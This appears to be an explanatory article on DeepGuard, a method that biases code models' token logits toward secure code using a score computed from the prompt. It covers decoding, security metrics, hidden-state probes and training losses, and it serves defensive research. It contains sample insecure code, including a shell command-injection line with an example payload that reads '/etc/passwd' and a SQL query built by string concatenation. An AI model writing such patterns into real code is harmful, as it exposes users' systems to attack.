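# Steering code models away from insecure code with a logit bias set from the prompt, and what it costs compared with checking every step

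## How does a model come to write insecure code, and how is its security measured?

A code model is a large language model that completes a partial program or writes one from a description. Much of the code these models write does what the user asked but is insecure, because it also lets an attacker do something else. The model picks each next piece of text using scores for the possible pieces. One remedy is to make secure code more likely by adding a small number to some of these scores and subtracting a small number from others. These adjustments are called a logit bias. The bias can be computed once from the prompt, with almost no overhead, or recomputed as the code grows, which can slow generation more than thirtyfold. DeepGuard, the system that Huang, Liu and colleagues present in *DEEPGUARD* (2026), computes it once from the prompt.

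### From prompt to token

A model processes and generates text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. It first converts each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers (24 to 36 in the models DeepGuard builds on). Each layer updates the vector at every position using information from earlier positions. The vector a layer produces for a token is the token's hidden state at that layer. One run through the whole stack is a forward pass.

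At the end of the pass the model converts the last token's final hidden state into one raw score for every token in its vocabulary, a step that *BUDDY* (2026), a paper on faster inference, sets out in its background. These raw scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one. If z(v) is the logit of token v and T is the temperature, a setting that the user picks, then

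P(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T),

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. Suppose two tokens have logits of 2 and 1. At temperature 1 the first is about 2.7 times as likely as the second. At temperature 0.1 the gap between them grows from 1 to 10, and the first becomes about 22,000 times as likely.

The model can then always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random according to the probabilities. A common compromise is nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold such as 0.95. This excludes unlikely tokens. The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

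Sampling temperature can affect how secure a model's code is. He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, introduced SVEN, a short trained sequence of vectors that pushes a model towards secure code without changing its weights. Lower temperatures gave clearly more secure programs with SVEN but made little difference without it.

A cache saves the model from reprocessing the whole text for each new token, which would make long programs very slow to write. For every earlier position, each layer stores two vectors, a key and a value, which are all that later positions need from it. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) divides generation into prefilling, in which the model processes the prompt and fills the cache, and decoding, in which it adds tokens one at a time and reads the earlier keys and values from the cache. A security method that reruns the model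 over the full text after every token loses this speedup.

### What a vulnerability looks like

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which the organisation MITRE maintains, is the standard numbered catalogue of software weakness types. CWE-78 is command injection: a program builds an operating-system command out of text from a user, and the user slips in a command of their own. Huang and colleagues illustrate it with a small web function that should list the contents of a directory named in the visitor's request. A model might write the decisive line like this:

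```python
subprocess.check_output(f"ls {dirname}", shell=True)
```

or like this:

```python
subprocess.check_output(["ls", dirname])
```

In the insecure line, the f-string inserts the visitor's text into the command, and `shell=True` passes the result to the system shell, which treats a semicolon as a separator between commands. A visitor who submits `photos; cat /etc/passwd` gets the listing and then the server's file of user accounts. The secure line doesn't use a shell, so `ls` receives the visitor's whole text as one directory name, finds no such directory and stops.

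The two lines are identical up to the opening parenthesis. The next token either starts an f-string or is a square bracket, and that choice largely determines whether the code is secure. On Linux, a command written as a single string containing a space normally won't run without `shell=True`, so a model that has started an f-string is likely to add that insecure setting. However, f-strings are not dangerous in themselves and are common in harmless Python.

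Other weaknesses come from code that is left out, so no token in the program marks it as insecure. He and Vechev show C programs in which the model's code allocates memory and uses it without checking that the allocation succeeded (CWE-476, null pointer dereference). In another of their examples, the code checks that an array index is below 3 but not that it is at least 0 (CWE-125, out-of-bounds read).

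### Why models write such code, and how often

A model learns to predict the next token of existing code, and plenty of that code is insecure. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) notes that models therefore pick up both good and bad practices. The flaws often occur in programs that run correctly, so functional tests miss them.

The prompt and the programming language also affect whether a model writes insecure code. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) ran 32 models on 119 programming tasks and inspected samples of the failures by hand. They concluded that models follow the shortest path that the language or the prompt offers. In the Python tasks on untrusted data (CWE-502), models mostly reused an unsafe file loader that the prompt had imported, and 80% of the working programs were insecure,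 compared with none in JavaScript, where the corresponding loader is safe by default. When the prompt imports an unsafe loader, it already contains the main warning sign, which is encouraging for a method that computes its bias from the prompt.

Missing knowledge only partly explains why models write insecure code. In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave six commercial models Python tasks that tend to lead to vulnerable code. When the prompts didn't mention security, between 9.9% and 33.1% of the answers were safe. Asking for secure code substantially improved all six models' results without retraining, so the models already had at least some of the relevant knowledge but hadn't used it.

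Estimates of how often current models write insecure code vary with the test. Santos de Moura and colleagues reported in October 2026 that, among the newest flagship models of seven families, the share of single answers that worked but failed a security test ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the security company Veracode found a known flaw in 38% of tasks across 18 models that same month, down from 44% in July. The best two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, still failed 27% of the time. Results also varied widely by type of flaw, with models passing 83.7% of the tasks on SQL injection but only 18% of those on cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script ends up in a web page.

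*AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, July 2026) reports worse results. Four leading models solved 83% to 95% of 200 tasks, but only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the security flaw being tested. Checkmarx, another security company, paid for the study, though it says it played no part in the design or conclusions. All these tests use tasks where a specific weakness is likely, so none of the figures measures how often everyday code is insecure.

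### Where one can intervene

Developers can train a model to write safer code using pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs, either by changing the model's weights or by adding a small trained part such as SVEN. They can also include security requirements in the prompt. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) cut scanner findings in generated web applications by a third with one fixed paragraph of requirements. During decoding, software can alter the logits or, in constrained decoding, force the output to obey stated rules. After generation, a scanner can flag flaws for a person or a model to repair.

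DeepGuard combines training with a bias at decoding. Changing the prompt takes fewer resources than the other methods and needs no access to the model's internals, but it doesn't prevent all vulnerabilities. *SecureForge* (2026) tested frontier models with prompts that asked for secure code and included a static analyser's guidelines, and more than 13% of the output was still vulnerable.

### Four ways to score a model

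A program that does nothing is secure, so a score that measures only security can make a model look better than it is. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) proposed two metrics that also take correctness into account, and Huang and colleagues use both alongside two older ones. Suppose a model writes 100 programs for one task, 80 of them pass the functional tests, and 60 of those 80 are also secure.

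| Metric | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | correct programs as a share of all samples | 80/100 = 80% |
| sec-pass@1 | correct and secure programs as a share of all samples | 60/100 = 60% |
| sec@1_pass | secure programs as a share of the correct ones | 60/80 = 75% |
| SVEN security rate | secure programs as a share of distinct programs that compile | needs more information |

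The 1 in these names is the number of attempts. More generally, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If c of the n samples for a task are correct, pass@k equals 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For k = 1, this is c/n. Researchers average the result over all tasks. Sec-pass@k uses the same formula, but c counts only the samples that are both correct and secure.

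Sec-pass@1 is DeepGuard's main metric and the closest to what a developer cares about. Sec@1_pass isolates security from programming skill, but it can be high for a model that rarely writes correct code. If one program in 100 is correct and that one is also secure, sec@1_pass is 100% and sec-pass@1 is 1%. Sec@1_pass is defined as an average over tasks, but the values that Huang and colleagues publish match the total number of correct and secure programs divided by the total number of correct ones. Tasks that a model rarely solves therefore carry less weight in the published values.

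The SVEN security rate comes from He and Vechev, who discard duplicates and programs that do not compile and then take the secure share of the rest. In the example, the 60 correct and secure programs might be copies of 12 distinct ones, and the 20 correct but vulnerable programs copies of 4. Of the 20 incorrect programs, 10 might fail to compile, while the other 10 might all be different and secure because they do almost nothing. That would leave 26 distinct programs, 22 of them secure, so the model's SVEN security rate would be 85% even though its sec-pass@1 is 60%.

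In practice, the gap between security rate and sec-pass@1 can be wider. Fu and colleagues tested a SVEN-hardened model with a security rate of 71.91% and a sec-pass@1 of 29.14%. One of the completions counted as secure consisted entirely of comments.

### The benchmark behind DeepGuard's figures

DeepGuard's scores come from part of CodeGuard+, a collection of 91 prompts in Python and C/C++ by Fu and colleagues. Each prompt is the start of a program, with comments describing what should follow. The main test covers the nine weakness types that also appear in DeepGuard's training data: path traversal, command injection, cross-site scripting, SQL injection, out-of-bounds reads, out-of-bounds writes, integer overflow, using memory after it is freed, and null pointer dereference.

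Most of the prompts are older than the benchmark, and Fu and colleagues reworked them so that a machine could check the results. For example, they replaced a MySQL server with a local database file and told the model to print what it had read. A unit test then checks whether the completed program works. For the directory listing, the test looks for a call to a suitable `subprocess` function with `ls` and the right directory among its arguments. An insecure program can pass as easily as a secure one because the unit tests are designed to check only functionality. Huang and colleagues check security with CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, which searches source code for known vulnerable patterns without running it and sometimes makes mistakes.

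They draw 100 completions per scenario, with temperature 0.1 and a nucleus threshold of 0.95. They report 18 test scenarios, the same number as in He and Vechev's original set, but their own list marks only 17, and their percentages correspond to whole numbers of programs out of 1,700, not 1,800. The missing scenario seems to be a second use-after-free task, which is in the 2023 set but not in the later list. The discrepancy is small, but each of the 17 scenarios is worth almost six percentage points, so a method can gain that much in sec-pass@1 by turning a single scenario from always vulnerable to always secure.

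A further 12 scenarios test weakness types absent from the training data, three for each type: improper input validation (CWE-20), buffer overflow (CWE-119), deserialization of untrusted data (CWE-502) and incorrect permissions on a critical resource (CWE-732). Some of these scenarios resemble those in the main test. For example, one buffer overflow task is to return the array value at an index the user supplies, which is nearly the same as the main test's out-of-bounds read tasks. Success on that task is weaker evidence that a method carries over to new weaknesses than success on a less similar type, such as deserialization.

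## What does adding a number to a token's logit change?

DeepGuard's bias is a list of numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary. DeepGuard adds the same list to the model's logits every time the model generates a token. Adding 1 to every logit would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between the numbers matter. Whether the bias prevents a vulnerability depends on how much more it adds to the secure token's logit than to the insecure token's, and on how much higher the insecure token's logit was to begin with.

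### The effect on the odds

The odds between two tokens, u and v, are the ratio of their probabilities. Both probabilities have the same denominator in the softmax formula, so it cancels out:

P(u)/P(v) = exp((z(u) − z(v))/T)

Here z is the logit and T the temperature. If the tokens have biases b(u) and b(v), and the software adds these before it divides by T, the odds become

P(u)/P(v) = exp((z(u) − z(v))/T) × exp((b(u) − b(v))/T)

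The bias therefore multiplies the odds by exp((b(u) − b(v))/T).

Suppose a model is writing Python code to run a system command, and the next token could be `os`, which often leads to the unsafe call `os.system`, or `subprocess`. At temperature 1, `os` is four times as likely as `subprocess`, so its logit is higher by ln 4, or 1.39. DeepGuard builds its bias from a table of token scores and shrinks the scores when the prompt looks safe. Huang and colleagues list scores of −0.45 for `os` and 0.75 for `subprocess`. If DeepGuard multiplies these by 0.6, the biases are −0.27 and 0.45, a difference of 0.72 in favour of `subprocess`.

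At temperature 1, this difference divides the odds of `os` by exp(0.72), or about 2.05, so they fall from 4 to 1.95. When the model writes one of the two tokens, it now writes `os` about 66% of the time, down from 80%.

### Low temperature turns the bias into a threshold

Under greedy decoding, the model picks the token with the highest sum of logit and bias. The bias changes that choice only if it favors another token by more than the gap between the two tokens' logits. In the example, the gap is 1.39 and the difference in bias is 0.72, so the model still picks `os` every time.

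DeepGuard's default temperature of 0.1 is close to greedy decoding. Dividing by 0.1 makes both the gap and the bias ten times as large. The larger gap raises the odds in favor of `os` from 4:1 to more than 1,000,000:1, and the larger bias divides them by about 1,340. The resulting odds are about 780:1, so `os` still has over 99% of the probability.

If the model instead prefers `os` by only 3 to 2, the gap is 0.41, less than 0.72, so the choice flips almost completely at low temperature.

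| Preference for `os` at temperature 1 | Temperature | Share of `os` without the bias | Share of `os` with the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 1 | 80% | 66% |
| 4 to 1 | 0.1 | 99.9999% | 99.9% |
| 3 to 2 | 1 | 60% | 42% |
| 3 to 2 | 0.1 | 98% | 4% |

Nucleus sampling removes most of the remaining randomness. With DeepGuard's threshold of 0.95, a token that has more than 95% of the probability after the temperature step is the only one the model can draw. The model with the 4 to 1 preference writes `os` every time, with or without the bias. Adding the bias changes the model with the 3 to 2 preference from always writing `os` to never writing it. For this difference in bias, the outcome is random only if the original preference is between about 1.5 to 1 and 2.8 to 1.

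A low temperature concentrates the bias's effect on close choices rather than strengthening it everywhere. At temperature 1 the bias shifts many choices a little, while at 0.1 it reverses the close ones and has almost no effect on the rest. If the logit gaps between secure and insecure tokens were spread evenly over a wide range, the average shift in probability would be the same at every temperature.

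All this assumes that the bias is added before the logits are divided by the temperature. Huang and colleagues' equation suggests that order because it adds the bias to the model's logits, but it omits the temperature. If the bias were added after the division, it would multiply the odds by exp(b(u) − b(v)) at every temperature. At 0.1, the share of `os` in the 3 to 2 case would then fall only from 98% to 97%, and a difference of 0.72 could reverse only preferences weaker than about 1.07 to 1. Switching the bias off at temperature 0.1 makes DeepGuard's code much less secure, which is easier to explain if the bias is added first.

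### The strongest preference a bounded bias can overturn

Every number in DeepGuard's bias lies between −1 and 1, so the biases of two tokens can differ by at most 2. Since exp(2) is about 7.4, an insecure token that is more than 7.4 times as likely as any other token at temperature 1 remains the most likely after the bias is added.

Most pairs of tokens have a lower limit, because the full difference of 2 requires extreme scores for both tokens and a prompt that looks as risky as possible. In Huang and colleagues' list of the tokens with the strongest scores, only `format` has a score of −1, and only `return`, `if` and `args` have a score of 1. The scores of `os` and `subprocess` differ by 1.20, which gives a limit of 3.3 to 1, so no prompt could make DeepGuard reverse the 4 to 1 preference in the example. The token `(f`, which combines an opening parenthesis with the start of an f-string,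 has a score of −0.30. Its limit against a token with a score of 0 is 1.35 to 1.

These limits apply to each choice separately, and a program contains many choices. A model that has written `os` can still continue with a harmless function instead of `.system`, which has its own score of −0.36. One reversed choice can also be enough, as with the square bracket in the directory listing.

Often several tokens could begin the secure version. *Beyond Heuristic Tuning* (2026), a paper on watermarking, gives the probability of a whole group of tokens after each of their logits rises by δ. The odds between the group and all other tokens rise by a factor of exp(δ), just as they do for a single pair. Deng, Seif and Xie (2026), in *Watermarkability*, derive the smallest δ that lifts a group from probability M to a target τ at temperature 1:

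δ = ln(τ/(1 − τ)) − ln(M/(1 − M))

Raising a group's total probability from 20% to 50% takes a logit bias of 1.39, which is the gap in the 4 to 1 example. Raising it from 20% to 99% takes 5.98, and from 0.1% to 50% takes 6.91, both well above DeepGuard's maximum of 2.

Secure options sometimes start out very unlikely. *SPLASH* (Rahman, Akil and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that has to hash a user's password and writes a plain SHA-256 hash, and the code passes its unit test. The secure alternative is bcrypt, a slower algorithm that mixes random data into each password, but it is rarely among the model's likely continuations.

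### Why code resists a fixed bias

How much a bias can affect the model's choice of token depends on how certain the model is. Researchers measure uncertainty as entropy, −Σ p(v) ln p(v), summed over the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. When the choice is between two tokens, a preference of 7.4 to 1 gives an entropy of 0.37, and below that value even DeepGuard's largest possible bias leaves the first choice unchanged.

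The best evidence on how code responds to a logit bias comes from watermarking, which marks a model's text so that software can later recognise it. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed a scheme that splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before each new token, using a random number generator seeded with the previous token. The software then adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token. A detector that uses the same rule can rebuild the lists and check whether a text contains more green tokens than chance would produce.

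This bias hardly affects a token that is nearly certain, because its logit stays the largest even when it is on the red list. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and δ is ln 2, or about 0.7, close to the difference in the `os` example. If all tokens are equally likely, the bias raises the expected share of green tokens from one half to two thirds, but if one token is certain, the share stays at one half. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use the C line `for(i=0;i<n;i++) sum+=array[i]` as an example of predictable text, because its first few tokens largely determine the rest.

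Measurements suggest that much of code is highly predictable to a model. *EARL* (2025), which studied models that write code for designing computer chips, found that more than 80% of tokens had an entropy below 0.15. If entropy is calculated with natural logarithms, the model gave its most likely token at least 28 times the probability of any other. A small minority of tokens had an entropy above 0.6, mostly at points that govern control flow or timing, such as conditions. Hardware code may be more rigid than Python or C, but *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), which examined models' written reasoning, also counts fragments of source code among the most predictable tokens.

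A larger bias would overcome this resistance, but the model would also write more incorrect code. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Who Wrote this Code?*, applied the green-list watermark to StarCoder, an open code model. Without a watermark, StarCoder solved 33.4% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, at the first attempt. With a watermark strong enough to detect reliably, it solved 25.3%. On DS-1000, a set of data-science tasks, the rate fell from 26.3% to 8.6%. In one program, the model's first choice after `return` was the correct function, `sum`, but `sum` was on the red list, so the model wrote `mean` instead and the program failed.

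As a remedy, Lee and colleagues propose SWEET, which adds the bias only where the entropy exceeds a threshold. With SWEET, StarCoder solved 32.6% of HumanEval and 18.8% of DS-1000 at the same standard of detection. A security bias should do less harm than a watermark bias of the same size, because its designers choose which tokens to favour, while a green list is random. However, the odds formula is the same for both, so a bias large enough to overturn a 100 to 1 preference for an insecure token could also overturn correct choices that the model was nearly sure of.

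Lee and colleagues also found that as they raised the entropy threshold, names grew from 26% to 63% of the tokens above it, and keywords, which often decide how a program branches, grew from 12% to 20%. Indentation almost disappeared. This is fairly good news for a security bias, since a vulnerability can depend on the name of a module or on whether the model writes `if` to start a check. But many of the uncertain names are variable names, which usually don't affect security. Models trained to follow instructions may leave even less room for a bias to change the output. For an instruction-trained version of StarCoder, Lee and colleagues tried entropy thresholds between 0.01 and 0.2, compared with 0.3 to 1.2 for the original, and values of δ up to 20 instead of 4.

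Models tend to be confident when they make insecure choices. Rahman and colleagues had 12 models write programs for 899 tasks with security tests. For 86% of the programs that worked but were insecure, the same model's other samples for that task were all insecure too. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, one of the five models that Huang and colleagues tested, wrote one of these programs. The program passed a user's expression to `eval`, which runs arbitrary Python code. The model was least certain on a different line, which defined a list of forbidden inputs.

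A model can repeatedly choose an insecure token even when the logit gap is small enough for a bias to close. At a temperature of 0.1, a model with a 3 to 2 preference for the insecure token picks it 98% of the time, and a difference in bias of 0.72 reverses the preference. To distinguish small gaps from large ones, researchers would need to measure the logits at the token where the secure and insecure versions first differ.

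### DeepGuard's temperature sweep

Huang and colleagues ran DeepGuard on Seed-Coder-8B at three temperatures:

| Temperature | pass@1 | sec@1_pass | sec-pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 77.65% | 88.79% | 68.94% |
| 0.4 | 82.24% | 90.84% | 74.71% |
| 0.1 | 86.59% | 93.21% | 80.71% |

They credit deterministic decoding, arguing that a low temperature keeps the model from generating unlikely continuations, which are often vulnerable. The threshold effect could produce the same pattern. If the trained model usually gives the insecure token only a slightly higher logit, or if the bias has already put the secure token first, a lower temperature makes the secure choice nearly certain. The sweep has no runs without the bias, so it can't separate the two explanations. Repeating it without the bias would show how much of the gain comes from the temperature alone.

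Most of the improvement came from more programs working rather than better security. Sec-pass@1 is the product of the other two columns, and pass@1 accounts for about 70% of its relative increase between 0.8 and 0.1. The secure share of the working programs rose by only 4.4 percentage points.

Other experiments suggest that a low temperature isn't safer in itself. He and Vechev saw a clear benefit only with SVEN. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*, found the reverse of DeepGuard's pattern. After light security training, CodeGen2 16B wrote secure code 80.86% of the time, and tuning the temperature raised this to 87.65%. They concluded that deterministic decoding amplifies insecure patterns in the training data, while more random sampling allows rarer, secure patterns to appear.

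Both results are consistent with the odds formula. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely token even more likely. If the odds at temperature 1 are 4 to 1 in favor of the insecure token, the model picks the secure one 20% of the time. At temperature 0.1 it almost never does, unless the bias is large enough to make the secure token the more likely of the two.

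## How is a security bias computed from the prompt?

DeepGuard computes its bias by multiplying a table of token scores, called the token prior, by a number that depends on the prompt. It builds the table once, during training. The number comes from the security analyzer, a small network that uses the model's hidden states to score how secure the prompt looks.

### Where in the model the warning signs are

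Earlier methods such as SVEN take their training signal from the model's last layer. Huang and colleagues suspected that this layer is a poor place to look for vulnerabilities because it mainly serves to predict the next token. To check, they trained a linear probe on each layer of five models. A linear probe is a simple classifier that turns a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state into a probability, in this case the probability that the code is vulnerable. They recorded how confident the probe was at each layer.

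| Model | Layers | Depth of the peak | Confidence at the peak | Confidence at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-Coder-8B | 32 | 29% | 0.9995 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 36 | 26% | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 24 | 30% | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 32 | 71% | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 28 | 100% | 0.88 | 0.88 |

In four of the five models, the signal weakens before the last layer. Huang and colleagues call this the final-layer bottleneck. In three of the models, the signal peaks less than a third of the way up, although they say the peaks are in the middle-to-upper layers.

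These figures measure a probe's confidence, which can be high even when the probe is wrong. Studies that measured how well probes classify code found a weaker signal but a similar pattern. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, trained probes on Python pairs from SVEN's dataset, also the source of DeepGuard's training data. For the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the best probe read layer 11 of 28 and classified 76% of held-out functions correctly. Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, tested the same model on C code and found the clearest signal at layer 19 and a weaker one at the last layer. So the one exception in the table may not hold for other data or for the instruction-trained version.

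The best layer also depends on the weakness. Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, probed Llama-3.1-8B on five types of weakness. The best layer was between layers 9 and 11 for four of them and the last layer for the fifth, improper checking of security certificates.

Yan and Yao also showed that a component can contain information about security without influencing what the model writes. They switched off attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between positions, one at a time. How much this changed the model's preference for secure code was almost uncorrelated with how well a probe could classify code from that head. This is less of a problem for DeepGuard, which uses the hidden states only to rate the prompt and then applies its bias to the logits.

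### Reading four layers at once

DeepGuard reads the last four layers, which fits the probe results poorly because the peak lies below those layers in all four models with a bottleneck. In Seed-Coder-8B, for example, the peak is at layer 9, while DeepGuard reads layers 28 to 31, counting from 0. Some of the signal may still reach those layers, because each layer updates the vector it receives instead of replacing it. Reading four layers did beat reading only the last one in Huang and colleagues' tests, but this is stronger evidence for reading several layers than for choosing the last four.

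For each token, DeepGuard has four hidden states, h₁ to h₄, each a vector of D numbers. It combines them with attention, the operation that models normally use to weigh earlier tokens. Here it weighs four versions of the same token:

1. Average the four vectors and multiply the average by a trained matrix to get a query, q.
2. Multiply each hᵢ by two other trained matrices to get a key, kᵢ, and a value, vᵢ.
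3. Compute a weight for each layer, aᵢ = softmax(q·kᵢ/√D), so that the four weights add up to one.
4. Add up the weighted values: h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + a₄v₄.

The weights change from token to token. In Seed-Coder-8B, the second-to-last layer often received more weight than the last.

The security analyzer takes the combined vector and adds 128 trained numbers that depend only on the token's identity. It passes these through three layers of 512, 256 and 128 units to score the token from 0 (vulnerable) to 1 (secure). Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a database query built by joining strings, `"WHERE id = '" + user_id + "'"`. The plus signs and the variable score close to 0, while ordinary tokens nearby score above 0.6.

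### Training on pairs

The training set has 803 pairs of programs in Python and C/C++. The two programs in a pair do the same thing, but one is vulnerable and the other is secure. Huang and colleagues leave the model's original weights alone and train small added matrices, a technique called LoRA, together with the analyzer. Training minimises a sum of three losses:

L = L_gen + 0.5 L_sec + 1.0 L_KL

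**The security loss** trains the analyzer to score the secure program higher than the vulnerable one. If s̄ is the average score of a program's tokens and Δ is the margin required between the two averages, then

L_sec = max(0, Δ − (s̄_secure − s̄_vulnerable)).

For example, if the margin is 0.3 and the secure program's average score is 0.6 against 0.5 for the insecure one, the loss is 0.2. The loss is zero once the secure program scores at least 0.3 higher. Because the analyzer reads the model's hidden states, training on this loss also changes the added matrices, and therefore the hidden states.

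**The generation loss** is the standard one for language models, applied only to the secure programs:

L_gen = −Σ ln P′(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where P′ is the probability that the model in training gives to each token tᵢ after the tokens before it. This teaches the model to write the secure version.

**The KL loss** keeps the model close to the original, so that it doesn't forget how to program. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical:

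L_KL = Σ P(v) ln(P(v)/P′(v)),

where P is the original model's distribution and the sum runs over the vocabulary.

The last two losses conflict wherever the original model prefers an insecure token. Suppose the training data always continues a certain piece of code with `subprocess`, while the original model gives `os` 80% and `subprocess` 20%. If both losses count equally at that token, as the weights suggest, their sum is lowest when

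P′(subprocess) = (1 + P(subprocess))/2 = 60% and P′(os) = P(os)/2 = 40%.

Even ideal training on these two losses would therefore only halve the probability of the insecure token. Real training, with five passes through the data and small added matrices, may change it less. If training stops partway, the two tokens can end up with similar probabilities, and a small bias can then determine which is more likely.

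### A score for every token

The token prior is separate from the analyzer and much simpler. During training, a token's score goes up by a fixed step when the token appears in a secure program and down by the same step when it appears in a vulnerable one. DeepGuard then clips the scores to between −1 and 1.

A token that appears in both programs of a pair moves up and then down again, so most scores stay near zero. The scores that move furthest belong to tokens that repairs often add or remove. Huang and colleagues list the strongest, leaving out very common words and punctuation:

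| Favoured tokens | Score | Penalised tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return`, `if`, `args` | 1.00 | `format` | −1.00 |
| `NULL` | 0.99 | `None` | −0.54 |
| `in`, `is` | 0.84 | `os` | −0.45 |
| `not` | 0.81 | `sql` | −0.42 |
| `_len`, `subprocess` | 0.75 | `request`, `.join`, `fake` | −0.33 |

Many of these make sense. A common repair in C adds a check such as `if (p == NULL) return 1;`, which contains three of the four highest-scoring tokens. The `format` method inserts text into a string, a common way to build an unsafe command or query.

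Other entries look like accidents of a small dataset. The word `fake` has the same score as `request`, which often marks data from a visitor. `None` has a worse score than `os`, although Python programmers usually check for a missing value by writing `if x is None`. The table gives `if` and `is` favourable scores but penalises `None`.

A fixed step also means that a score reflects how often a token appears on each side, not how dangerous it is. All the published scores between the two limits are multiples of 0.03, which suggests that this was the step size. If so, the score of `os` comes from 15 more steps down than up, over five passes through 803 pairs.

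### From the prompt's score to the bias

When a user submits a prompt, the model processes it once. The analyzer scores each of its tokens, and DeepGuard averages these scores to get s̄. The bias for the whole vocabulary is then

b = (1 − s̄) × T/(max|T| + ε),

where T is the token prior, max|T| is its largest absolute value and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Since `format` has a score of −1, the division changes almost nothing, and the bias for each token is simply its score times 1 − s̄.

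For a prompt with an average score of 0.4, the multiplier is 0.6, as in the earlier example with `os` and `subprocess`. A prompt that the analyzer rates as safer, at 0.8, gets a third of that bias:

| Token | Score in the prior | Bias when s̄ = 0.4 | Bias when s̄ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return` | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| `subprocess` | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| `(f` | −0.30 | −0.18 | −0.06 |
| `os` | −0.45 | −0.27 | −0.09 |
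| `format` | −1.00 | −0.60 | −0.20 |

At temperature 1, the weaker bias multiplies the odds of `subprocess` against `os` by only 1.27, compared with 2.05 in the earlier example.

### How much the prompt's score reveals

Because the scores are averaged, a single dangerous line affects the bias less in a longer prompt. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens that all score 0.7, so the multiplier is 0.3. If five of them are instead part of a dangerous expression and score 0, the average falls to 0.665 and the multiplier rises only to 0.335. Averaging obscures most of the danger even when the analyzer locates it precisely, as in the database example.

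The scores also have no fixed zero point. The security loss depends only on the difference between two programs' averages, so subtracting 0.2 from both would leave the loss unchanged. But subtracting 0.2 from a prompt's score would raise the multiplier by 0.2. Training teaches the analyzer to judge which of two programs is safer, while DeepGuard uses its score as an absolute rating of a single prompt.

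Melo and colleagues found a large gap between these two tasks. They looked for a single direction in the hidden states that separates vulnerable code from secure code. In 87% to 88% of pairs, the vulnerable program lay further along this direction than its repaired version. But a probe that judged programs individually reached an AUROC of only about 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is the chance that the probe rates a random vulnerable program as riskier than a random secure one. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network didn't help. DeepGuard may do better because it trains the hidden states along with the analyzer, whereas Melo and colleagues didn't train the models they studied. Wiryadi also obtained a usable ranking of pairs involving unfamiliar weakness types, but left a calibrated threshold for single programs to future work.

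DeepGuard's task is harder in one respect, because a prompt is usually an unfinished program that doesn't yet contain the vulnerability. The analyzer has to recognise when the model is likely to write one. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy showed that this is partly possible in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026). They made small changes to prompts, such as replacing a single letter, and trained probes to predict from the last prompt token's hidden state whether the resulting code would be both correct and secure. The probes' average AUROC was about 0.70, with 0.83 for command injection and 0.78 for SQL injection.

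For weaknesses that depend on one local choice, such as a weak algorithm or an unsafe setting, the average was 0.67. Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that a model determines the overall structure of a function, including any checks, before it starts writing, but makes local choices only when it reaches them. They trained a separate probe for each model, language and weakness, while DeepGuard uses one analyzer for all of them, so its prompt scores may be less informative than those of the probes.

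### The same direction for every prompt

In the bias formula, the prompt affects only the multiplier. For any two tokens u and v,

b(u) − b(v) = (1 − s̄) × (T(u) − T(v))/(max|T| + ε).

The prompt changes only the strength of the bias. The multiplier is never negative, so if the bias favours token u over token v for one prompt, it never favours v over u for another. If a prompt about a database query and a prompt about copying data into a buffer both score 0.4, each token gets the same bias under both prompts. Huang and colleagues also tested a static bias with a constant multiplier of 0.5, the same multiplier DeepGuard would use for any prompt that scores 0.5.

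The bias raises `subprocess` by as much in the buffer task, which is written in C, as in a Python task, but the harm is limited because the model's own logits already give that token almost no probability in the C task. The added matrices can also respond to the details of each prompt, as the original weights do. A single direction is a problem mainly when the same token is plausible in two tasks but safe in only one.

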